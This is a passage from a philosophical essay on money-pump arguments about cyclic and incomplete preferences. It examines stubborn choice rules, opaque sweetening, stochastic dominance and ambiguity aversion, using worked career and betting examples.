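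Refusing C is the only choice that goes against the agent's preferences, and the agent avoids the money pump only by making it. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz conclude that the agent will pay because they assume a rational agent would take C at the last offer, but a stubborn agent refuses it.

A candidate would also avoid the fee if they expected to obey the rule when offered B but give in when offered C. They would refuse A− because they prefer C to it, and finish with C. But they would then have to refuse B while expecting C, which is also against their preference. Either way, the candidate has to resist an offer they would like to accept.

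Another way to defend cyclic preferences is to deny that the candidate could have kept A for free. On this view, the candidate cannot make their later self refuse C when the first offer comes, so they cannot secure the plan of keeping A. Gustafsson answers that only their cyclic preferences prevent them from securing it. A stubborn candidate can secure A despite having those preferences, provided they can rely on themselves to act against a preference later.

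### More rounds of offers

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the Upfront Money Pump by adding earlier rounds with higher fees, until the agent pays more than a million dollars at the start. Two rounds are enough to make trouble for the stubborn candidate. Suppose the dean offers these contracts in order, and refusing all of them leaves the candidate with A for free:

1. A less 6 cents
2. B less 5 cents
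3. C less 4 cents
4. A less 3 cents
5. B less 2 cents
6. C less 1 cent

Once the candidate has refused the first three offers, *T* contains a version of every post. The refused version of A bars every version of B, that of B bars every version of C, and that of C bars every version of A, including the free one. If the candidate then suspends the rule, they choose as they would without it. At the last choice they would take C less 1 cent over A. Expecting that, they would take B less 2 cents at the choice before, and expecting that, they take A less 3 cents at the first.

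The candidate can foresee this from the start, but it does not help. The rule bars B less 5 cents and C less 4 cents when the dean offers them, but it does not yet bar A less 3 cents. The candidate also prefers losing 3 cents to losing 6, so they refuse the first offer. They end up paying 3 cents for a post they could have kept for nothing. The rule saves them only the cost of one round, and the loss grows with each extra round as long as the fees stay too small to affect how they rank the posts.

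The candidate could instead keep what they hold whenever the rule bars every option. They would then keep A and pay nothing, but they would be refusing C less 1 cent, which they prefer to A, even though their refusals count against both contracts equally. This fallback protects them by favouring the status quo, which stubbornness itself does not do.

### Soured options on every branch

John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump begins with a choice between branches. Suppose the candidate has no contract yet and must go to one of three offices, each with two contracts. B− and C− are the associate and assistant posts minus the same small fee.

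| Office | Contracts | What the candidate prefers there | Where the version without a fee was |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | A−, B | A− | West |
| North | B−, C | B− | East |
| West | C−, A | C− | North |

The outcome reading gives no protection. The candidate could not sign anything when they chose an office, so they arrive having turned nothing down. Whichever office they choose, they pay a fee for a post that another office offered without a fee.

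The result changes if the candidate holds A at the start and has to give it up to enter the East or North office. The rule then bars B− at the North office because A is better, so the candidate must take C there. They prefer C to what they would get at either of the other offices, so they go north and pay nothing.

Neither Gustafsson nor Rabinowicz regards this pump as clear exploitation. Someone who starts with A and leaves with C− has made an exchange they like, and the exploiter had to give up an assistant professorship to collect the fee. The failure matters more if the rule is meant to exclude every dominated strategy, as it is in *There are no coherence theorems*.

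The plan reading blocks soured options on separate branches when preferences have gaps, but here it blocks every option. The candidate can plan to leave with any of the six contracts, but for each one there is another they prefer. A is worse than C, B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and each soured contract is worse than its original. The rule therefore bars all six plans before the candidate has moved. It also bars every available plan in the Standard and Upfront Money Pumps, where each plan leads to something worse than another plan would.

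Thoma's norm against covered options avoids this problem. A covers A−, because the candidate prefers A to A− and to everything they prefer A− to. Nothing covers A. The candidate prefers C to A, but C doesn't cover A, because they prefer A to B and don't prefer C to B. The norm therefore excludes A−, B− and C−, and allows A, B and C. The candidate must take B at the East office, C at the North office and A at the West office, in each case against their preference between the two contracts there.

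This solution works only if the agent remembers the options it has turned down. Gustafsson's naive agent, which considers only the options still available, can reach B in the Standard Money Pump and then accept A−, because A is no longer available to cover A−.

### Ahmed's self-regulation and a roll of the die

Arif Ahmed's self-regulation also uses a list of the prospects available at the start. In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate would not pick A− from a list that also contained A, B and C, because A covers A−. Self-regulation therefore requires them to refuse the fee, as they have another choice that does not lead to a prospect they would have rejected.

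Gustafsson objects that the argument for paying still applies to such an agent. He reports two replies from Ahmed. The first is that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if this argument shows they are irrational. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant, because he wants to know whether cyclic preferences are rational. The second is that an agent should hold its later choices fixed and then choose an option whose prospect it would have picked from the complete list. Gustafsson thinks this assumes the point in dispute, because it is nearly the same as self-regulation.

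The Self-Regulation Money Pump is designed to exploit such agents anyway. Suppose the dean will decide the candidate's post by rolling a die. Before the roll, the candidate can pay $10 to accept whatever post comes up, with no further offers. If they refuse, the dean rolls and then offers to exchange the resulting post for one they prefer, for $20. A−−, B−− and C−− are the posts less $20.

| Roll | Refuse every offer | Pay before the roll | Swap after the roll |
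|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A− | C−− |
| 3 or 4 | B | B− | A−− |
| 5 or 6 | C | C− | B−− |

Whatever the roll, the candidate prefers the swap to the post they have, so if they refuse to pay $10 before the roll, they expect to pay $20 after it. Either way they have a one-in-three chance of each post, so they prefer to lose the smaller amount and pay before the roll. Refusing every offer would have given them the same chances for free. Self-regulation does not prevent this, because paying early and swapping later are both worse than refusing everything, so whichever the candidate chooses, they expect a prospect they would have rejected.

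A stubborn candidate on the outcome reading may do no better. Suppose they refuse to pay early and the die shows 1. They have A and can swap it for C−−. They have turned down only a gamble with equal chances of A−, B− and C−. The rule bars C−− only if they strictly prefer that gamble to getting C−− for certain, and Gustafsson's description of the preferences doesn't settle whether they do. If they don't, the rule allows the swap.

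One could instead count the refused gamble as the outcome it would have given on this roll. The candidate has then turned down A−, but they prefer C−− to A−, so the rule still allows the swap. The same holds after the other rolls, because they prefer A−− to B− and B−− to C−. The candidate foresees that they will swap. Before the roll they have turned nothing down, so the rule does not forbid the early payment, and they make it.

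The candidate escapes the pump if they prefer the refused gamble to each post less $20, but not to any of the posts without a fee. The rule would then bar every swap, so they would keep whatever the die gave them. Cyclic preferences don't guarantee this attitude to gambles, so stubbornness alone is no defence against the pump.

The plan reading is more promising here than in the trees without chance. The candidate prefers refusing everything to paying early and to swapping after every roll, so this reading bars both of those plans. But they could also plan to swap after some rolls and not others. Suppose they preferred any plan that improved the result for some rolls and left the rest unchanged. They would then prefer swapping only on a 1 or 2 to never swapping. Swapping on a 3 or 4 as well would be better still, and adding a 5 or 6, which means always swapping, would be better again. But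 they prefer never swapping to always swapping, so their preferences among these plans would run in a circle, and the rule would bar all of them.

Without those further preferences, the plan reading can allow the candidate to refuse everything. They must then keep A when they would rather have C−−, B when they would rather have A−−, or C when they would rather have B−−.

The pump assumes that the candidate compares gambles by the probability of each post, regardless of which roll produces it. People with cyclic preferences might resist this assumption. On every roll, always swapping gives a better result than never swapping, so a candidate who compared the gambles roll by roll would prefer always swapping. Gustafsson notes that these two ways of comparing gambles contradict each other for anyone with these preferences. Someone who thinks rationality requires both therefore has an argument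 against cyclic preferences that doesn't involve an exploiter.

### What transitivity was doing

Thornley's proof for incomplete preferences assumes that strict preferences are transitive. This assumption does two jobs, and the Standard Money Pump undermines both.

If preferences are transitive, whenever the rule bars an option, it also bars everything worse. But suppose a candidate prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A, and has already turned down A. The rule bars B, which is worse than A, but allows C, which is not. The candidate can then choose only C, even though they prefer B, so following the rule means acting against a preference.

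Transitivity also rules out circles, so any finite list of plans includes at least one that no other plan beats. An agent looking for such a plan in the Standard Money Pump would move from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A without ever finding one.

Ruling out circles is enough for the second job but not for the first. Take an agent that prefers P to Q and Q to R, with a gap between P and R, so that its strict preferences don't form a circle. Suppose it turns down P for R, and then someone unexpectedly offers it Q. On the outcome reading, the rule bars Q because it is worse than P, which the agent turned down, but allows R. The agent therefore has to keep R although it prefers Q. If the agent had known about the later offer, the plan reading would have prevented this by barring the plan of ending with R, because Q was available and better. The agent would then have taken P.

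### Choosing against one's own preference

Foresight could explain the refusal of B in the Standard Money Pump, but it could not explain a refusal in the case Dougherty describes in *A Deluxe Money Pump*. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. A seller offers to let her swap a pint of vanilla for one of strawberry if she also pays some money, then a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, then a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla. Jones prefers to accept each trade, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she has the same three pints and less money.

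A stubborn Jones who makes the first trade must refuse the second, because it would leave her with less money and an extra chocolate in place of her original vanilla, which is worse than what she started with. But if she holds her decision about the last trade fixed, she prefers to accept the second.

Dougherty admits that this argument covers only agents whose preferences for one more pint don't depend on what they already have. He also assumes that Jones's decisions don't influence one another, because her choices leave her preferences unchanged and she decides solely by those preferences. A stubborn Jones does not decide solely by her preferences, since what she has given up affects what she will accept. The argument therefore does not show that she would lose money, but she avoids the loss only by acting against a preference.

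Gustafsson thinks overriding a preference in this way is irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes are supposed to include everything the agent cares about. If the candidate cares about keeping to a policy, their ranking of the contracts should already reflect that. So when the dean offers C and the candidate prefers it to A, all things considered, nothing they care about is left to count in favour of A.

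One could answer that the candidate avoided paying because they were willing to keep A. Gustafsson accepts that this might be a good reason to adopt a plan at the start, but denies that it is a reason to follow the plan later. By the last offer, the fee no longer matters, and the candidate has only A and C to choose from. This objection is stronger than the sunk-cost objection to stubbornness when preferences merely have gaps, because here the refused option has to outweigh a preference.

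Thoma gives the best reply. If the candidate could choose among all three contracts at once, they would prefer another to whichever one they picked. If it is always irrational to choose something when a preferred alternative is available, the candidate cannot choose rationally. A rule that excludes only covered options lets them pick any of the three, and so already allows them to pass over a preferred option. Thoma argues that allowing this in a series of choices is no more objectionable, once norms of rationality can apply to the series as a whole.

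Gustafsson can respond that only A and C remain at the last offer, and taking C leaves no preferred alternative behind. The comparison with a three-way choice works only if contracts that are no longer available still count, which Decision-Tree Separability rules out. Thoma's reply is therefore persuasive to someone who already rejects that principle, but it gives others little reason to reject it.

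Thoma also argues that preferences between options can misrepresent what a person cares about, which here is prestige and pay. A candidate who suspected this would have some reason not to act on their preference for C over A. But the suspicion would equally be a reason to reconsider the three preferences until they no longer formed a circle, which is what Gustafsson thinks the candidate should do.

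Even if the reply succeeds, it supports a weaker rule than stubbornness. In the Upfront Money Pump, Thoma's norm requires the candidate to refuse A− but lets them take B. They go against a preference once, when they refuse to pay although they prefer A− to the B they expect to get. Stubbornness makes them refuse B and C as well, although neither involves a fee. In the Standard Money Pump, the norm lets the candidate swap A for C and then C for B, and stops them only when the dean asks for money. Stubbornness stops them one swap earlier, at C, even though the swap to B is free.

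## How chance and new information get round the rule

The rule protects an agent with transitive preferences in any finite tree without surprises or chance events, but a single coin toss is enough to defeat the outcome reading. In this section, A and B are again the lucrative career and the unpaid one, at (0, 10) and (10, 0).

### Two offers after a coin toss

Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it career A if a fair coin lands heads and career B if it lands tails. After the toss, a recruiter makes one offer. If the agent has A, the recruiter offers B−, at (9, 0), in exchange. If it has B, the recruiter offers A−, at (0, 9). The agent knows all this in advance and can refuse either offer.

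On the outcome reading, the rule allows both swaps. The agent gives up A for B− after heads and B for A− after tails, and it has a preferential gap between the two options in each case. Counting the ticket itself as something the agent had turned down would not change this, because neither B− nor A− is worse than the ticket. The ticket averages 5.0 under both weightings, and B− and A− each score 5.4 under one of them.

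The agent has four plans:

| Plan | After heads | After tails | Average (love, money) | Score with love 0.6 | Score with love 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | A | B | (5, 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Swap only after heads | B− | B | (9.5, 0) | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Swap only after tails | A | A− | (0, 9.5) | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Swap either way | B− | A− | (4.5, 4.5) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that accepts whichever offer comes lowers its average from (5, 5) to (4.5, 4.5), which is worse under both weightings. The recruiter could bring the average down further, to just over (3⅓, 3⅓), because the rule lets the agent swap A after heads for any unpaid career with a love score above 6⅔, and B after tails for any loveless career with a money score above 6⅔.

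The agent does not have to accept either offer, so the pump is non-forcing. But suppose the agent expects to accept both, and before the toss someone offers to keep the recruiter away for a fee that lowers the ticket's average to (4.9, 4.9). The agent strictly prefers this to the (4.5, 4.5) it otherwise expects, so it pays, although it could have kept (5, 5) by refusing every offer. The outcome reading allows this because the agent has not yet turned anything down.

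### Whether the agent has lost anything

An agent that swaps does not end up with something it likes less than what it gave up, however the coin lands. After heads it has B− instead of A, and after tails it has A− instead of B. There is a gap in each case, so after the toss the agent has no preference between what it has and what it gave up.

Whether this is a money pump depends on what a prospect includes. If a prospect is only a list of outcomes with their probabilities, swapping whichever way the coin lands gives a souring of the ticket in Gustafsson's sense, because the agent still has an even chance of each kind of career, and each is slightly worse. If a prospect also includes which outcome follows each side of the coin, swapping does not give a souring, because B− after heads is not a worse version of A after heads.

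The same puzzle, known as *opaque sweetening*, appears in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). A coin toss decides which of two opaque boxes holds item A and which holds item B, and someone then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The chooser prefers neither item to the other, and adding a dollar to either one does not make it preferred. The right-hand box offers the same even chance of A or B as the other box, plus a dollar, which seems a good reason to take it. Yet the chooser knows that it holds either A and a dollar while the other box holds B, or B and a dollar while the other box holds A, and in neither case do they prefer its contents. In the careers example, refusing both offers is like taking the box with the dollar, and swapping either way is like taking the other box.

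Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue that the chooser may take either box. They defend *Competitiveness*, the principle that an action is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. They apply it only where the action does not affect how likely each state is. Swapping either way passes this test. Taking both swaps in the Single-Souring Money Pump fails it, because A− is worse than the A the agent could have kept. A defender of the outcome reading could therefore accept Competitiveness and say that the rule blocks every real loss in these two cases, since the coin toss produces no real loss.

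This defence becomes much weaker when the agent plays more than once. Suppose it collects ten matchsticks after each heads and ten marbles after each tails, and that marbles and matchsticks replace love and money in its two weightings. After each toss, the recruiter offers to swap the prize for nine of the other kind. If the first toss lands heads and the second tails, an agent that accepts both offers ends up with nine of each. Given how the coin fell, it is worse off than if it had refused both and kept ten of each.

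An agent who accepts every offer over a hundred tosses ends up with a collection that is worse under both weightings whenever there are between 37 and 63 heads, which has a probability of more than 99%. On the outcome reading, the rule never forbids accepting an offer, because each new prize makes the collection better than any the agent gave up in earlier rounds. The whole series can't be defended as competitive either, since in nearly every state the agent would have done better by refusing every offer. A person chooses a career only a few times, but a way of choosing that almost certainly ends badly when repeated is hard to call harmless when used once.

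### Stochastic dominance

Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents the disagreement about opaque sweetening as a clash between four principles. We can apply them to the careers by adding a reversed ticket, which gives B after heads and A after tails.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | A | B |
| Reversed ticket | B | A |
| Swap either way | B− | A− |

1. *Neutrality* requires indifference between gambles that give the same outcomes the same probabilities. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two tickets.
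2. The *Strict Dominance Principle* requires it to prefer the reversed ticket to swapping either way, because B is better than B− after heads and A is better than A− after tails.
3. By *Sensitivity to Sweetening*, which carries a preference across an indifference, it must then prefer the original ticket to swapping either way.
4. But the *Never Worse Principle* implies that rationality does not require this preference, because swapping leaves the agent with nothing worse than it would have had, whichever way the coin lands.

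Few people would give up the second or third principle, so the choice is between Neutrality and the Never Worse Principle. Doody points out that the best reason for accepting either is also a reason to reject the other. Neutrality appeals to people who think states matter only through the outcomes and probabilities they produce. People who accept the Never Worse Principle think it also matters how the options compare in the actual state.

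Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, side with Neutrality. Their principle, *Stochastic Dominance*, requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome of either gamble, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as preferred, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. The agent must therefore prefer the ticket to swapping either way. The ticket gives an even chance of something at least as good as A, while swapping gives none, and the same is true of B. The two gambles give equal chances of something at least as good as A−, and likewise for B−. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also recommends this test for outcomes that the agent cannot compare.

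An opponent might reply that the agent may adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information. After the toss, it will not prefer the career it could have kept, so it need not prefer the ticket now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the same reasoning would support wrong conclusions in other cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ after heads and A after tails, and another gives A after heads and A+ after tails. The agent should be indifferent between them before the toss, even though it knows that it will not be indifferent afterwards, when one has yielded A+ and the other A. Likewise, someone offered bets on heads and on tails knows that one of them will turn out better than not betting, but may be required to decline both. A defender of deference has to explain why an expected lack of preference should guide the agent now when these other expected attitudes should not.

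They also argue from what the agent cares about. In the careers example, the ticket gives an even chance of ten points of love, while swapping either way gives an even chance of nine. The same is true of money. The ticket is therefore better for both love and money, and the agent does not need an exchange rate between the two to see this.

Bales and colleagues distrust arguments that split outcomes into parts like this. In one example, a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for casual clothes in another, with a coin toss deciding which goes where. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to each. The left-hand box then has an even chance of holding both a suit and the casual voucher, a combination the chooser likes far more than any other. Valuing the suit, the vouchers and the dollar separately would favour the right-hand box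 because of the dollar, which is clearly wrong. The objection is sound for goods whose value depends on what comes with them, but it doesn't affect the agent in the careers example, which adds its weighted scores for love and money.

For agents whose values are less tidy, Francis and Gustafsson have an argument that doesn't split outcomes. It assumes transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, which lets an agent ignore any states in which two gambles give the same outcome. It also assumes that when one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, the agent doesn't care which side of a coin yields which. Let U be unemployment, at (0, 0), which is no better than A or B in any respect, and consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

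| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | U |
| 2 | U | B | A |
| 3 | B | U | A |
| 4 | B | A | U |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by exchanging U with A, or U with B, between two states. The agent should be indifferent to each exchange, so by transitivity it should be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. These differ only in which of the first two states yields A and which yields B. The agent should therefore be indifferent between the original ticket and the reversed one, so it should prefer the original to swapping either way.

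Anyone who still holds that swapping either way is harmless has to reject one of these assumptions. Bales and colleagues fairly object that a verdict based on equal chances can disappear when the probabilities shift slightly. If a die had placed the items in Hare's boxes with odds of five to one, the two boxes would no longer offer matching chances. The verdict about the careers agent is less fragile, because swapping either way has a lower average under both weightings as long as the probability of heads is between 7/19 and 12/19, or roughly 37% and 63%.

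### A loss that only averages reveal

The recruiter could also offer the same career, D at (4.9, 4.9), whichever way the coin lands. The agent has a gap between D and each of A and B, so on the outcome reading it may swap either one for D. If it always swaps, it ends up with D for certain, even though it strictly preferred the ticket, which averages (5, 5). Stochastic Dominance does not rank the ticket against D, because neither A nor B is better than D, so the loss shows only in the averages.

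Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a puzzle about whether averages should decide such cases. Mira loves both marbles and matchsticks, and someone offers her a coin toss. If it lands heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles. If it lands tails, she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept as a gift, but she does not prefer either result of the toss to what she has. Lederman finds it hard to see what could explain a preference for the game, since Mira has no special liking for gambling. This thought rests on *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second.

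Under Negative Dominance, the careers agent should not have preferred the ticket to D, and it loses nothing by accepting D. The earlier pair of swaps can't be excused by the same principle, because the agent prefers A, which is a possible prize of the ticket, to A−, which is a possible prize of swapping either way.

Lederman also shows that Negative Dominance can conflict with the independence axiom. If Mira values gambles on marbles alone, or on matchsticks alone, by their averages, the axiom requires her to prefer the game. Francis and Gustafsson reject Negative Dominance. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday to an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone could sensibly prefer the fixed package to the gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears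 (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, use a related conflict to argue against incomparability.

The careers agent can explain why it prefers the ticket to D: the ticket offers more love and more money on average. But this will satisfy only people who already think averages should decide, so D is weaker evidence against the outcome reading than the swaps for B− and A− are.

### What the agent would have done after tails

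The plan reading bars the plan of swapping whichever way the coin lands, because the agent strictly prefers refusing both offers. It permits the other three plans (swapping only after heads, swapping only after tails, and refusing both offers), because there is a gap between any two of them.

Oddly, this means that what an agent may choose can depend on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Suppose two agents with the same preferences have both seen the coin land heads. Both hold A, neither has refused anything, and the recruiter offers each of them B−. The first may accept because it would have kept B if the coin had landed tails, but the second must refuse because it would have swapped B for A−.

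These agents have the same record of past offers. In the cases without chance, a stubborn agent had to remember what it had given up. Here it has to know what it would have chosen in a situation that never arose. Decision-Tree Separability rules out letting either fact influence a choice, but the second influence is harder to defend as only a comparison between the agent's result and something it turned down.

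An agent that hasn't made up its mind about tails faces a further difficulty. Let *p* be the probability that it swaps after heads and *q* the probability that it swaps after tails. Its prospect then scores:

- 5 + 0.7*p* − 1.2*q* when love counts for more
- 5 − 1.2*p* + 0.7*q* when money counts for more

Lowering *p* and *q* by the same amount raises both scores by half that amount. So if the agent can randomise, any plan with some chance of each swap is worse than another plan it could have followed. An agent that tossed its own fair coin at each offer, for example, would average (4.75, 4.75). To obey the rule, the agent has to exclude at least one of the swaps.

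The simplest way to do that is to decide before the toss. An agent that intends to swap only after tails must refuse B− after heads, even though it has a gap between B− and A and may have come to like the idea of swapping. This is close to resolute choice, because after the toss the agent can no longer change what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

*Prospectism*, the theory Hare favours for opaque sweetening, has a similar gap between single choices and whole plans. It permits an option if that option has the highest expected utility on some coherent way of completing the agent's preferences. It forbids the plan of swapping either way, because the ticket is better on every completion. But it permits both swaps when the offers are considered one at a time, since a completion that favours love supports the first and one that favours money supports the second. In *Prospectism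 and the weak money pump argument* (2015), Peterson shows that prospectism can permit a series of choices that the agent knows will bring a sure loss, and counts this as a reason to reject it. The coin-toss case is calculated from the definitions of stubbornness and is not a version of Peterson's pump, but it raises the same worry about the outcome reading.

### Paying not to find out

The toss changed what the agent held without changing how it compared careers. News can also change an agent's preferences between gambles, even if its preferences between outcomes stay fixed. Elga and Gustafsson use such a change to exploit *ambiguity-averse* agents, which prefer to bet on known chances rather than unknown ones.

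Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers a $100 bet on a fair coin landing heads to a $100 bet on drawing red. It also prefers a bet on tails to a bet on black. Its preferences are complete and transitive, so preferential gaps do not cause this problem.

Now suppose the agent will learn whether the coin and the ball *match*, which they do if the results are heads and red or tails and black. Elga and Gustafsson prove that at least one of its two preferences will then disappear or reverse whatever it learns:

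1. If the results match, the bets on heads and red pay in exactly the same cases, so the agent is indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the bets on tails and black.
2. If they do not match, heads pays exactly when black does, and tails exactly when red does. The agent either regards red as at least as good as heads or strictly prefers heads.
3. If it regards red as at least as good, it no longer prefers heads to red on either answer.
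4. If it strictly prefers heads, it must also prefer black to tails, because these bets now pay in the same cases as heads and red. It then no longer prefers tails to black on either answer.

Besides completeness and transitivity, the proof assumes little more than that an agent ignores what a bet would have paid in states the agent has ruled out.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet at its lowest average payoff within that range. It values the bet on heads at $50 and the bet on red at $40. Once it learns whether the results match, the chance of heads becomes the same as the chance of red if they do, or of black if they don't. Either chance could be as low as 40%, so the value of the bet on heads falls to $40 in both cases.

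The agent starts with the bet on heads less $1. An exploiter first offers to end the dealings if the agent pays another dollar. If the agent refuses, it learns whether the results match and may then exchange its bet for the one on red for free.

| Bet | Value before the news | Value after either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads less $1 (held at the start) | $49 | $39 |
| Heads less $2 (first offer) | $48 | $38 |
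| Red (second offer) | $40 | $40 |

The agent foresees that it will take the bet on red whatever it learns. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to a bet it now values at $40, while accepting leaves it with one it values at $48. So it pays the dollar to avoid the information, even though it could have kept the original bet by refusing both offers.

An expected-utility maximiser is safe from this. Its expected utility for a bet X before the news is an average of its expected utilities afterwards:

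EU(X) = P(match) × EU(X given a match) + P(no match) × EU(X given no match)

If red were at least as good as heads after either answer, red would have to be at least as good beforehand. The careers agent is safe too, because it uses a single set of probabilities and this equation holds under each of its weightings.

### Past preferences or present ones

What stubbornness does here depends on whether it uses the agent's preferences at the time of refusal or its present ones.

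If past preferences count, then on the outcome reading the bet on heads less $2 goes into *T* once the agent refuses to pay. At that point the agent values it at $48 and the bet on red at $40, so the rule bars the bet on red whatever the agent learns later. The agent foresees that if it refuses, it will keep the bet on heads less $1, which it prefers to the bet on heads less $2, so it refuses to pay.

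The agent escapes the money pump by ignoring what it has learned. After the news, it values its own bet at $39 and the bet on red at $40, so it has to act against a strict preference. Transitivity doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses one ranking to rule out options and another to choose. Thornley's proof links two strict preferences into a chain, which works only if the agent holds both at the same time.

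The drawback is clearest when the results match. The bet on red then pays in exactly the same cases as the bet on heads, without the $1 deduction. Swapping would certainly gain the agent a dollar, but the rule forbids it because of a comparison the agent made before it knew the results matched.

If the rule uses the agent's present preferences, the agent can still act sensibly over the dollar, but it loses the protection. After the news, it values heads less $2 at only $38, so having refused that bet doesn't stop it from taking red. The agent expects to make this swap, so it pays the first fee. The rule doesn't prevent that payment either, because *T* was empty when the exploiter asked for the fee.

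On the plan reading, the agent can also plan to respond differently to the two answers. By its initial preferences, the best plan is to refuse the fee, then swap if the results match and keep its bet if they don't. This plan is worth $49.50, because it pays the same as the bet on heads less $1, except that half the time it saves the dollar. If past preferences count, the rule bars every other plan. The agent then uses part of the information, but when the results don't match, it must keep a bet worth $39 to it instead of taking one worth $40.

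If the agent's present preferences count, the plan reading of the rule forbids paying the fee at the start and then requires the agent to take red after either answer. The agent pays nothing, but ends up with a bet it initially considered worse than paying the fee.

Elga and Gustafsson give another version for agents that do not look ahead. The agent starts with the bet on red plus $1, which it values at $41, and swaps it for the bet on heads less $1, which it values at $49. After the news, it swaps that for the plain bet on red. It ends up with a dollar less than if it had kept its first bet, however the coin lands and whatever colour the ball is.

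Judging options by its past preferences again protects a stubborn agent. It gave up red plus $1, so the rule bars plain red, and it keeps heads less $1 even though it would now rather swap. Using its present preferences causes a different problem, because the agent now prefers red plus $1 to both available bets and the rule bars both. If it suspends the rule and follows its preferences, it takes plain red and ends up with $1 less than if it had kept red plus $1.

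Past preferences are not the better choice in general, because most news gives an agent good reason to reassess what it refused. Suppose the careers agent turned down C for B and then learned that C's employer had been about to fail, so C would have led to unemployment. If someone now offers it A−−, the rule still bars the swap if it uses past preferences, because C looked better than A−− at the time, but allows it if it uses present ones. Few people would want to refuse a job because it seems worse than another job they had wrongly thought was good.

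An agent that treats ambiguity as a source of preferential gaps is in a better position. Suppose it prefers one bet to another only if that bet has a higher average payoff at every chance of red from 40% to 60%. Bewley and Levi have proposed theories on which ambiguity produces gaps similarly. This agent has no initial preference between heads less $1 and red. If it learns that the results match, it prefers red, because swapping then gains $1 for certain, but if they do not match it has a gap. It can therefore refuse the fee, swap after a match and keep its bet otherwise, without going against any preference it has at the time. On the outcome reading, it may still pay the fee if it expects to swap after both answers. The plan reading rules out paying, because swapping only after a match is worth $49.50 at every chance in the range, while paying is worth $48.

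## Missed gains, and rules that look ahead as well as back

Even if an agent gives nothing up, it can end up with less than it could have had. Suppose the careers agent is in A, the lucrative career at (0, 10), and a recruiter offers to swap it for B, the unpaid one at (10, 0). If the agent refuses, the dealings end. If it accepts, the recruiter then offers to swap B for A+, at (0, 11). The agent knows all this from the start. This *single-sweetening case* has the same structure as the Single-Souring Money Pump, except that the last offer is a better version of A instead of a worse one.

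The agent has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A+, but strictly prefers A+ to A. Its preferences therefore allow it to refuse the first offer and stay in A, although two swaps would have given it the same career with more pay.

On the outcome reading, stubbornness makes no difference here. The agent has turned nothing down before the first offer, so it may keep A. If it swaps, A goes into *T*, but neither B nor A+ is worse than A, so it may take either. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each choice keeps A half the time, gets B a quarter of the time and gets A+ a quarter of the time. On the plan reading, the agent starts with plans that lead to A, B and A+. The rule bars the plan of keeping A because A+ is better, so the agent must make the first swap.

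The agent could miss out on more than one point of money. If the second offer were a loveless career at (0, 15), the agent would still have a gap between that career and B, because both score 6.0 when love counts for more. It might therefore stay at ten points of money when it could have had fifteen. If the offer were any better, the agent would strictly prefer it to B, foresee accepting it, and so make the first swap.

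### Whether a missed gain counts against the agent

A missed gain is not exploitation as Gustafsson defines it. The agent that stays in A pays nothing and has what it would get by refusing every offer. The recruiter gains nothing from the refusal. Gustafsson's principle against the two swaps in the souring pump does not apply, because it concerns an agent that passes up an option and later picks a worse version of it, whereas this agent takes the worse version first and never reaches the better one.

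There is also a reason not to forbid every missed gain. Suppose the agent can accept a loveless career today at one point of money, or wait, and the pay on offer rises by a point each day without end. Whenever it accepts, it would have done better to wait another day, and if it never accepts, it gets nothing. Even with complete preferences, no agent that wants more money could obey a rule against ending with anything worse than what was available, though it could easily obey a rule against paying for what it could have kept. This supports drawing the line where Gustafsson draws it, but only for endless series of offers, because in a tree with two choices the agent has a best version of that career to aim for.

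The usual complaint about the souring pump applies to missed gains too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes that complaint with a story about Abraham, who reaches the foot of a mountain and picks one of two incommensurable options, although he could earlier have had a better version of the one he picks. Its moral is that decisions that each seem defensible can together serve very badly what a person cares about over time. Someone who turns down B and stays in A also ends up with a worse version of something they could have had, and it is hard to see why the order of the offers should matter to them.

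Gustafsson's own principle of precautionary backward induction forbids a choice with a possible downside and no possible upside. Keeping A leads only to A, while swapping leads either to B, which is not worse than A, or to A+, which is better. The principle therefore rules out keeping A, so the agent must swap.

Stubbornness makes precautionary backward induction apply more often. Without stubbornness, an agent that refuses A might later take A−. A stubborn agent that has refused A cannot end up with anything worse than A. If it could also end up with something better without choosing irrationally, precautionary backward induction requires it to refuse A. An agent that combines the two therefore never accepts an option when a better one is available later. The combination does not help with the two recruitment agencies, where the northern agency offers A− and B and the southern one offers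 A and B−. Each agency has a career that is worse than one at the other, so the principle cannot be used to choose between them.

### Keeping what one has

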